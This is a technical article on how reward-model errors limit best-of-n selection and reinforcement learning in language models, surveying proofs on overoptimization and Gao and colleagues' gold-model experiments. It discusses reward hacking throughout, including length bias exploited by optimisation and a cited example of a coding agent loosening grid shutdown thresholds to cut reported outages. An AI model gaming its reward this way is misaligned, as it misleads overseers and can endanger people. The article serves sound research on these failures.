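# Reward-model reliability as a limit on reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection in language models

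## Reward models, their two uses, and the claim that they set the limit

A language model samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. A reward model is a second model that scores an answer to a given prompt, and the score is meant to track the answer's quality or correctness. Developers use the score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, they have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model by making rewarded behaviour more frequent, so that it writes higher-scoring answers from the start. In both cases, the score replaces human judgement or a check against the truth, which would be impractical to obtain for every answer.

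*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration of the method with language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train a model that summarises Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Researchers have since used reward models for other tasks, such as filtering training data (*RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

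A reward model's scores are estimates, and some are wrong. How much those errors matter depends on how the model produces its scores and how heavily the developer relies on them.

### How a reward model learns to score

Most reward models begin as language models. Developers take off the final layer, which would predict the next word, and attach one that outputs a single number, written r(x, y) for a prompt x and an output y. The usual training data are pairwise comparisons: a labeller reads two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns these marks into scores by assuming that the chance of preferring one output depends only on the gap between the two:

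P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The gap is therefore the log odds of the preference. Equal scores mean 50%, a gap of 1 means a 73% predicted preference, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log P(preferred output beats rejected output)

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred output scores one point higher than the other output, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of outputs unlike any in the comparisons, so the model's scores for those outputs are extrapolations.

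The labels also contain errors. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine outputs per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons, for about 33,000 prompts. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted those groups' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, and the preferences of a fifth group, left out of training, with 69.6% accuracy. These reward models are roughly as good as one more labeller, but they are wrong, or at least disagree with a labeller, in more than a quarter of comparisons.

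Where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, developers can train the reward model on correctness labels instead. The model then outputs a probability that the solution is correct, and the loss (binary cross-entropy) penalises it for putting a low probability on the true label. An outcome reward model learns from a label on the whole solution, usually obtained by comparing its final answer with a known one. A process reward model learns from a label on each step of the chain of thought, the written reasoning before the final answer. A generative reward model writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) uses "generative" more broadly, to include models that express the score as the probability of a word such as "yes".

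### Best-of-n

In reinforcement learning, the language model that writes the outputs is called the policy. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the policy. The developer draws n outputs independently from it for one prompt, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues did this with up to 512 summaries and described the result as a mildly optimised policy that needs no training.

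Best-of-n produces a new distribution over outputs by shifting the original policy's probability towards high scores. If a set of outputs makes up a fraction q of what the policy writes, and the reward model scores that set above all the rest, best-of-n returns a member of it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. An output from the top 1% by score is therefore returned 1% of the time with a single sample and 63% of the time with n = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, by the reward function's own ranking, the best-of-n output beats a fresh sample from the original policy at most n/(n+1) of the time. This limit is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 100. Beyond n = 100, additional samples can barely raise the win rate and mainly select outputs with more extreme scores.

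### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The training program draws a prompt, the policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it. The program subtracts a penalty if the response has become much more probable than it was under the original policy. An algorithm, in these works proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses with high totals become more likely, and the cycle repeats. Writing π for the policy in training and π₀ for the original, the total for one response is

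R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

and the objective, averaged over responses, is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient β sets the price of drift. KL divergence, the measure of drift, is the average over the new policy's outputs of the log of how many times more probable each has become:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E over y drawn from π of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is in nats. It is zero for identical policies. A policy that produced only the best 1% of the original's outputs, in the same relative proportions, would have a divergence from the original of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

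For best-of-n no training run is needed to find the figure. The standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers state it as an equality. Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound, and that the gap can be wide. With only two possible outputs, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), however large n grows, while the formula keeps rising. The formula comes close when each individual output is so rare that the same one hardly ever turns up twice among the n samples, which is the normal situation for long text. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, likewise lists the expression as a bound.

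Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. The final summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues ended 14 and 18 nats away, against 5.2 for their best-of-512. By the formula, best-of-n would need about 180 million samples per prompt to reach 18 nats. This comparison is rough because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that divergence grows very differently with optimisation under the two methods, and advises against using it to compare how hard each has optimised. A policy can diverge in ways unrelated to the reward.

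It helps to know where the penalised objective leads if training runs to its end. The best possible policy has a closed form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential function of its score. With β = 0.05, the value used for both of those final summarisation policies, one extra point of score multiplies an output's relative probability by e²⁰, close to 500 million. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows that even a small error in the score can outweigh a large difference in original probability.

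### The claim and the argument behind it

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper on checking mathematical reasoning, names both uses of a reward model, reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, and then states that "the resulting system is only as reliable as the reward model itself". The paper gives this as a reason for studying reward models and doesn't argue for it separately. Its experiments bear on the claim only for best-of-n selection, since they kept the policy fixed and didn't train it with reinforcement learning.

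Taken literally, the claim that the reward model sets the limit is too strong. If a policy already answers 99% of questions correctly, a reward model that scores at random still leaves the system right 99% of the time. The reward model can limit only the improvement over the policy. The claim is also nearly empty if reliability is measured as Lightman and colleagues measure it, by how often the reward model picks a correct solution in best-of-n, because that is also how often the best-of-n system is correct. The claim has content when reliability means something a developer can measure beforehand, typically accuracy on held-out examples from the reward model's training distribution (the kinds of prompts and outputs it learned from, and their frequencies). The question is then whether a reward model that does well on these examples will also do well when used for selection or training. The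 argument for why it may not, and why this matters so much for reasoning, has five steps.

1. The optimiser works from the score alone. Neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning has other information about quality, so a scoring error in an output's favour counts exactly as much as a real merit.
2. Raising the score moves outputs away from the reward model's training distribution.
3. The reward model's errors grow there, and selection favours outputs whose errors are in their favour.
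4. True quality therefore levels off or falls, even as the score continues to rise.
5. In reasoning, correct solutions are often already among the samples, so better scoring yields better answers.

Step 1 holds by construction, except for the KL penalty, which measures distance from the reference model rather than quality. Researchers often call the score the proxy reward and call the quality it is supposed to measure the true reward.

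Step 2 depends on the reward model's training data. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the data included few outputs of the kind that using the reward model would produce. Developers can widen the distribution by collecting comparisons in rounds, as Stiennon and colleagues did. The data for their last reward model included thousands of pairs written by policies already optimised against an earlier one, though they still describe the comparisons as coming from a relatively narrow distribution of summaries. The people who built these systems took steps 2 to 4 seriously enough to add a safeguard, the KL penalty, to the training objective. One of the two reasons Stiennon and colleagues give for it is to keep the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on, and *Secrets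 of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the same reason. Ouyang and colleagues say they added it to mitigate overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has levelled off or begun to fall.

Step 3 combines two effects that are easy to confuse. The first can occur without any change of distribution. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Gao and colleagues point out that an output chosen for its high score then owes part of that score to noise, so an output scoring two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in true quality. This kind of noise shrinks the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues suggest that true quality falls because of the second effect, in which the reward model learns a rule that works in the training distribution but fails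 outside it. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model may learn to score length itself, and optimisation will keep lengthening answers after length has stopped helping.

Tests by Stiennon and colleagues show that such a fault can be detected in a reward model before anyone optimises against it. They had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often the reward model preferred the improved version. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate set of human judges. When the edits also made the summary shorter, the rate was 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. The overall figure hides this bias towards length, which optimisation will exploit.

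Step 4 has a weak form, in which quality levels off, and a strong form, in which it falls. Almost any imperfect scorer should produce the levelling off. A fall requires errors that are large enough, and common enough among high-scoring outputs, to outweigh the real improvements. Stiennon and colleagues did see labellers' preferences decline under heavy optimisation. The argument gives no figure for how much optimisation a given reward model can take before quality falls, though it suggests that a better one should take more. Training practice offers a little support for this. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a 2024 comparison of preference-training methods, reports that reducing the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 helped runs with larger reward models (70 billion parameters) but not runs with smaller ones. The paper links this to earlier findings that improved reward models are harder to overoptimise.

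Step 5, unlike the others, concerns what a good scorer can gain. A single logical error anywhere in a long chain of thought can spoil the solution, so a policy may solve a hard problem only occasionally. If it succeeds in 2% of attempts, 100 attempts will include at least one correct solution 87% of the time. The scorer then has to recognise it. Lightman and colleagues report that their process reward model regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the policy solved at a low single-digit percentage rate. A vote among the final answers would be unlikely to help on such a problem unless the wrong answers were widely scattered.

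### One bad output in a thousand

A reward model can score very well on random pairs and still fail when used for best-of-n selection. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is bad but outscores everything else, and that the reward model orders all other outputs perfectly. It is right on about 99.8% of random pairs from the policy, because only about one pair in 500 contains a bad output. A single random sample from the policy is bad 0.1% of the time, but best-of-n returns a bad output whenever the n samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 9.5% for best-of-100 and 63% for best-of-1,000, although the reward model and its accuracy on random pairs are the same in both cases. If the developer cut the frequency of bad outputs to one in 10,000, the probability for best-of-1,000 would fall to about 9.5%, so making the error ten times rarer offsets a tenfold increase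 in n.

Reinforcement learning can be more sensitive to reward-model errors. Suppose again that β = 0.05 and, for simplicity, that all the good outputs have the same score. In the closed-form solution above, bad outputs make up half of what the optimal policy writes once they score 0.05 × log 999, or about 0.35 points, higher than the good ones. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.35 corresponds to a predicted preference of less than 59%, so the reward model need only slightly favour the bad output.

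The same arithmetic helps the developer when the rare output is a good one. If one sample in 1,000 is a correct proof and the reward model ranks it first, best-of-1,000 finds a correct proof 63% of the time. If another one in 1,000 is a convincing wrong proof that scores higher than the correct one, and the rest are plainly wrong, best-of-n succeeds only when the samples include a correct proof and no convincing wrong one. Its success rate is 8.6% at n = 100, peaks at 25% near n = 700, and falls to about 5% by n = 3,000.

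## What proofs show about choosing by an imperfect score

Whether true reward levels off or falls under optimisation depends on how a reward model's errors relate to output quality. With a mathematical model, researchers can state an explicit assumption about this relation and derive how best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning will affect the true reward.

### Noise unrelated to quality

Write an output's score as S = V + X, where V is its true reward and X is the error. Suppose that both are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X², and that the error is independent of the true reward. The outputs with score s then have an average true reward of

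E[V | S = s] = s · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

When the true reward and the error have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, as in the example from Gao and colleagues. For best-of-n, let aₙ be the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 2.5 for n = 100 and 3.2 for n = 1,000. The winning output has an expected score of aₙ√(σ_V² + σ_X²) and an expected true reward of aₙσ_V²/√(σ_V² + σ_X²). If both variances are 1, the best of 100 outputs has an expected score 3.5 points above average and an expected true reward 1.8 points above average. For n = 1,000, these rise to 4.6 and 2.3.

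Such a reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly, which is close to the accuracy that Ouyang and colleagues measured against their labellers' choices. Selecting by its score achieves 71% of a perfect scorer's gain at every n. If real errors were like this, developers could optimise as hard as they liked against a reward model of ordinary accuracy.

Part of this conclusion holds without assuming a normal distribution. As long as the error is independent of the true reward, a better output is at least as likely as a worse one to exceed any given score. Any method that favours high scores, including best-of-n and the KL-penalised optimum, therefore ends with an average true reward no lower than the original policy's, though the optimisation may bring no improvement. When true reward does fall, the error either has an unusual distribution or depends on the kind of output.

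### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, for example as 1/x³. Extreme values are rare, but not nearly as rare as in a normal distribution.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a result about keeping only outputs that score above a threshold. If the score's error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept outputs eventually returns to its level without selection. This happens because an extreme score is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extremely good output. Suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ when x is large. Outputs scoring at least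 10 then have an average true reward of about 0.3, and those scoring at least 30 have about 0.1. If the error were also standard normal, an output scoring 10 would have an expected true reward of 5.

A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Kwa and colleagues show that if the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The construction moves a small amount of probability onto outputs with enormous scores. Suppose that outputs scoring above 10,000 make up one in a trillion of the original policy's outputs, in line with the 1/x³ tail, and one in a thousand of the new policy's. The average score rises by about 15 points, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. Raising the mean of a standard normal distribution by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats. When the divergence is as small as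 0.02 nats, the average of a light-tailed true reward hardly changes.

The KL penalty works well when the score S is the sum of true reward V and error X, and the two are independent and light-tailed. The optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(S/β), up to normalization, and this factor equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the distribution of true reward shifts just as it would under a perfect scorer with the same β. If true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero.

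The heavy-tail theorem proves only that the bad policies exist. Whether training would find one depends on the training dynamics, and Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence would more likely grow together. Bounding the score removes the problem, but it also loses information when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with financial returns.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, using random token sequences and, for Starling, 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The score distributions looked approximately normal, except for Starling on random sequences, where the evidence was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average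 score. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and the tests measured the score, not the error.

### Error that depends on the output

If the tails are light, something else must explain the falls that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues attribute them to dependence between error and true reward, and give an example in which the dependence is mild. True reward is standard normal. The score equals the true reward, except that outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 also receive normal noise with variance 4. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, so the reward model is unbiased in the usual sense.

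Raising the score threshold can still lower the average true reward, from about 0.74 among outputs that score at least 1 to about 0.32 among those that score at least 4. This happens because a middling output with a large error in its favor is much more common than an output with a true reward of 4. Kwa and colleagues give the limit for very high thresholds as 0, but direct calculation gives 1, since the highest scores eventually go to the best outputs in the noisy band. Either way, the gain stays small, whereas with independent normal noise it would grow without limit.

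Real reward models can also have errors in a consistent direction, such as the bias toward longer summaries that Stiennon and colleagues found. Such errors can reduce true reward below its starting point.

### Low average error and a poor choice

A rare, overrated output barely affects average error, just as it barely affects accuracy on random pairs. Suppose scores and true rewards both run from 0 to 1. The reward model correctly gives ordinary outputs 0.99, but one output in 10,000 has a true reward of 0 and gets a score of 1. The mean squared error over the original policy's outputs is 0.0001, so the typical error ε, its square root, is only 0.01. But best-of-10,000 lowers the expected true reward from 0.99 to 0.36, and a policy trained until it produced only the highest-scoring outputs would get a true reward of 0.

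Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this kind of failure into general theorems. They fix a prompt, an original policy π₀ and a reward model whose mean squared error over π₀'s outputs is ε². They then ask about regret, the amount by which a method's expected true reward falls short of that of some good comparison policy. How far errors can grow depends on a quantity that this account will call the concentration ratio:

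C(π) = E over y drawn from π of [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become, and C averages the multiple itself. It is 1 for the original policy and 100 for a policy that writes only the best 1% of the original's outputs in their original proportions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E over y drawn from π of |score − true reward| ≤ √C(π) · ε

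An error of 0.01 on the original distribution can therefore become an average error of 0.1 for a policy with a concentration ratio of 100, and of 1 for a policy with a ratio of 10,000. Best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as probable, so its average error is at most √n · ε. The error can come close to this limit. The worst case for a given n is an error of √n · ε on every output in a set that makes up 1/n of the original outputs. Best-of-n returns a member of that set 63% of the time.

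This formalises steps 2 to 4 of the argument for the claim: optimisation raises the concentration ratio, a higher ratio permits larger errors, and the errors can outweigh the gain. Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection rule avoids the problem entirely. For any method that uses samples and scores, and any C of 16 or more, there is a true reward and a reward model with mean squared error ε² for which the method's regret is at least ¼√C · ε against a comparison policy whose concentration ratio is at most C. Low error on the training distribution can therefore guarantee good results only relative to policies that stay fairly close to the original.

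### Choosing n, and what pessimism guarantees

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues bound the regret, up to a constant factor, by

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √n · ε

where R is the largest possible reward and C belongs to the comparison policy. The first term falls as n grows, because more samples make it likelier that a good output is among them. The second rises, because more samples also make it likelier that a badly overrated output is among them. A matching lower bound shows that the second term isn't an artefact of the proof: for every large n there are cases in which best-of-n has a regret of about √n · ε.

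Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed bound shrinks only as fast as ε^(2/3), whereas the best achievable rate is ε. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which has to control both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the score.

Best-of-n does much better when the comparison policy makes no single output more than C∞ times as probable as the original policy does. The first term then becomes R · exp(−n/C∞), and setting n close to C∞ log(R/ε) brings the regret to the best achievable rate in ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Problems with right and wrong answers fit this condition. If the policy solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a policy that wrote only its correct solutions would make each of them 50 times as probable, so C∞ = 50. With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and all constants set to 1, the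 bound is lowest at about n = 200, where it is 0.16. It rises to 0.32 at n = 1,000 and reaches 1, where it guarantees nothing, at n = 10,000. The omitted constants could change these figures a good deal, but the bound would still fall and then rise as n grows. For harder problems, both the best n and the lowest value of the bound are larger.

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose rests on pessimism, which means lowering the score of outputs on which the reward model is uncertain. Their method doesn't estimate uncertainty output by output. It treats rarity under the original policy as the danger sign, because a small average error over that policy's outputs says least about the rare ones. Each output gets the weight

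w(y) = max{0, (score(y) − λ)/β}

with λ set so that the weights average 1 over the original policy's outputs. The program first draws n samples to estimate λ. It then draws a fresh batch, accepts each output with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

The weight grows in a straight line with the score, while the optimum under a KL penalty grows exponentially. With β = 0.05, one extra point of score adds 20 to the weight here, against a multiplication by e²⁰ under the KL penalty. No output can become more than about R/β times as probable as it was, however many samples the developer draws. The guarantee, again up to a constant, is

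regret ≤ √C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

Setting β = ε/√C makes the three terms equal and matches the lower limit for any method. This setting needs roughly R√C/ε samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Additional samples may lower performance that was above the guaranteed level, but they never push it below that level. Huang and colleagues note that optimisation with a KL penalty can fail to meet this guarantee whatever the value of β.

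In practice, β is hard to choose because the right value depends on ε and C, which the developer usually doesn't know. The same is true of n, but the theory shows that a pessimistic method with a poor β fails less severely than best-of-n with a very large n.

Two papers from 2026 dispute how badly best-of-n does in this comparison. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring a reward model by its mean squared error, because doubling every score changes the error but not the output that best-of-n selects. They instead measure a reward model by how often it misorders two random outputs, and a selection method by its win rate, the chance that the selected output beats a fresh sample from the original policy. By these measures, well-tuned best-of-n is optimal, and the pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse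 than a variant they propose. They add that tuned best-of-n had also mostly done better in the earlier paper's experiments.

The two sets of theorems are compatible because one concerns win rate and the other concerns expected true reward. A win rate counts how often outputs lose without measuring how bad they are, and Sriraman and Block show that a low rate of misordered pairs doesn't guarantee a high expected true reward. Their win-rate result therefore suits a chatbot competing for preference votes better than a system in which a rare output could do serious damage. They also confirm that a large n can still hurt performance, and prove that their variant, which penalises outputs that are unlikely under the original policy, avoids this decline.

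Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a bound for best-of-n that stays finite as n grows. They first rescale the scores and the true rewards so that both are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the original policy's outputs. For unlimited n, the regret is then at most

(largest error) · (1/√q₁ + 1/√q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the original policy's probabilities of writing a top-scored output and a truly best one. This looks more reassuring than a term that grows with √n, but regret on this scale can't exceed 1 anyway. If q₁ and q₂ are both one in 10,000, the bound has content only when the largest error is below 0.005, so that the reward model never misplaces any output by more than half a percentile. Aminian and colleagues also analyse a softened selection that picks among the n samples at random, with higher scores more likely. It has the tighter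 bound when the largest error is well above the typical one, which is the situation in the example of the worthless output. A tighter bound suggests better performance without proving it.

### How much the comparisons can buy

The results so far take the reward model as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a fixed amount of preference data can support, whatever reward model a developer fits to it.

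In their model there is a large pool of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The developer has M pairwise comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a KL budget of K nats. The original policy chooses without regard to reward, so its average is μ. The gain Δ is the optimised policy's expected true reward minus μ, and it satisfies

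Δ ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof limits the gain twice, once through the budget and once through the data.

For the budget, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any function f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Take f to be t times the reward's distance above μ, for some positive t. Under the original policy the average of exp(f) is at most exp(t²σ²/2), because the rewards are normal. Dividing by t gives

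Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

and the best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Every other response still has an expected reward of μ, so choosing it adds nothing. The gain is therefore at most the expected value of Z, the amount by which the best relevant response in the comparisons exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The average of exp(tZ) is at most the sum of the separate averages, which gives (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t yields

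Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

and minimising over t gives the second half of the bound.

The budget half of the bound is fairly tight. Best-of-1,000 uses 5.9 nats, which allows a gain of up to 3.4σ, and a perfect scorer would gain 3.2σ. The data half grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1 and a budget too large to limit the gain, the bound is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for 1,000,000, so a thousand times as much data raises it by 38%. The useful budget grows from 7.6 to 14.5 nats over the same range.

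Aouad and colleagues show that a developer with M comparisons can come within a constant factor of the bound by picking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414 responses, the best of which should be about 3.3σ above the mean. Noisy labels do not change the upper bound, and they reduce what the developer can achieve only by a constant factor.

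True reward does not fall in the theorem. The construction scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels, so expected proxy reward equals expected true reward under every policy. Unlabelled responses score μ. A reward model that fell back to the average whenever it had no evidence would waste a large KL budget but wouldn't be overoptimised. Trained reward models extrapolate instead, and their extrapolations can be too high.

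The bound's main assumption is that rewards are independent, so a label on one response gives no information about any other. This assumption fails when a reward model extrapolates correctly. Suppose quality depends only on length, but the developer doesn't know in which direction. Comparing one long response with one short one shows which is better. The developer can then pick the best of 1,000 unlabelled responses and gain 3.2σ, although the data half of the bound allows only 1.5σ for M = 1. The budget half still holds because it doesn't assume independence between responses. Reward models are useful because they generalise from labelled outputs to new ones, so the data half can't serve as a limit on real reward models. However, Aouad and colleagues report that the gains of trained reward models closely follow a √(log M) curve, which suggests that the slow growth extends beyond the cases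 this derivation covers.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar model to study an agent that optimises a proxy without restraint, and allows a limited form of generalisation. Outcomes fall into known groups that share the same true reward within each group. The groups are independent, so a label applies to a whole group but gives no information about other groups. This kind of generalisation barely changes the bound above, because M comparisons reach at most 2M groups, and with p = 1 the figures are the same. Breaking the bound requires a pattern that holds across groups, as length does in the example.

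Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if full optimisation is to be safe. Let v be the safety threshold, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Let u be a figure close to zero that reflects how well an agent does, at best, by maximising a proxy with no information in it. Let a be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any one outcome or group. The proxy must then contain at least

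(1/a) · [v log(v/u) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

The bracket reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The proxy has to identify many safe outcomes because most will turn out to be unattainable, and dividing by a accounts for this.

With v = 0.5, u = 0.001 and a = one in a million, the requirement is about four million bits, and a comparison supplies at most one bit. That is a lot of labelling but far from impossible, and the knowledge a reward model gains from pretraining also counts towards the requirement. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for a coding agent. They suppose that a single outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that a safe plan would have to list millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but the conclusion that the requirement is prohibitive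 depends on these sizes, which nobody has measured.

In the noise models the original policy is an average starting point, but in this paper it is a good one. Almost all the outcomes a capable agent could bring about are worse than doing nothing in particular, so an agent that searches far from ordinary behaviour with a poor proxy will probably end up somewhere bad. In the paper's example, a coding agent that runs an energy grid is rewarded for few outages, so it loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which raises the risk of a blackout. Best-of-n is less exposed to this danger than reinforcement learning because it can return only what the original policy writes.

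Marklund and colleagues also prove that, for any limit above zero on how much information a proxy may contain, some proxy within that limit improves on the best uninformed policy if the optimisation is weak enough. The theorem requires some of the best uninformed policies to be truly better than others. A poor reward model can therefore still be useful under light optimisation.

### Which assumptions real reward models meet

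None of these theorems can prove that its assumptions hold for a particular reward model. The assumption of independent error is the easiest to reject, because the length bias that Stiennon and colleagues measured is an error that clearly depends on the output. Heavy tails look unlikely for the two models that Kwa and colleagues tested, but other models may differ.

Mean squared error is harder to check. When the only evidence is pairwise preferences, nobody observes the true reward on a numerical scale, so developers have no value of ε to put into the bounds. When answers can be marked right or wrong, developers can estimate ε, but only as an average. The lower bounds come from worst cases, in which the errors fall where they do the most harm. These bounds show that a low average error can't rule out a bad result, but they don't show how often trained reward models come close to the worst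 cases.

A test on 1,000 random outputs will miss an error that affects one output in 10,000 about 90% of the time, so a developer who wants to find errors this rare has to check the outputs that optimisation selects.

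## Experiments with a large model in place of the human judge

Checking the outputs that optimisation selects takes many labels. To trace how true reward changes as n grows, researchers need enough labels at many values of n to detect small differences. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these labels from people by using a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, the proxy. After the proxy has selected or reinforced some outputs, the gold model scores them, and the experimenters treat its score as the true reward.

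### The design

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT. A GPT-3 policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The gold model was deliberately larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper that used this design, explains that a much larger gold model imitates human preferences, which are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

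The researchers then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. They set the original policy's average score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

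### The two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and R the average gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the initial rise and β the later decline. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.) Both values differ between methods and depend on the proxy.

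The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about n = 1,400 and a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. The curve is nearly flat around this peak. Best-of-100 gains 1.18 standard deviations, and best-of-60,000 still gains 1.16. A developer would therefore lose little by stopping at n = 100 and would avoid most of the sampling.

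The peak for reinforcement learning is more sensitive to β than the peak for best-of-n. With α = 1 and an invented β of 0.5, reducing β by 20% to 0.4 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 7.4 nats to 20. The same percentage reduction in the best-of-n example moves its peak from 6.25 nats to 9.8.

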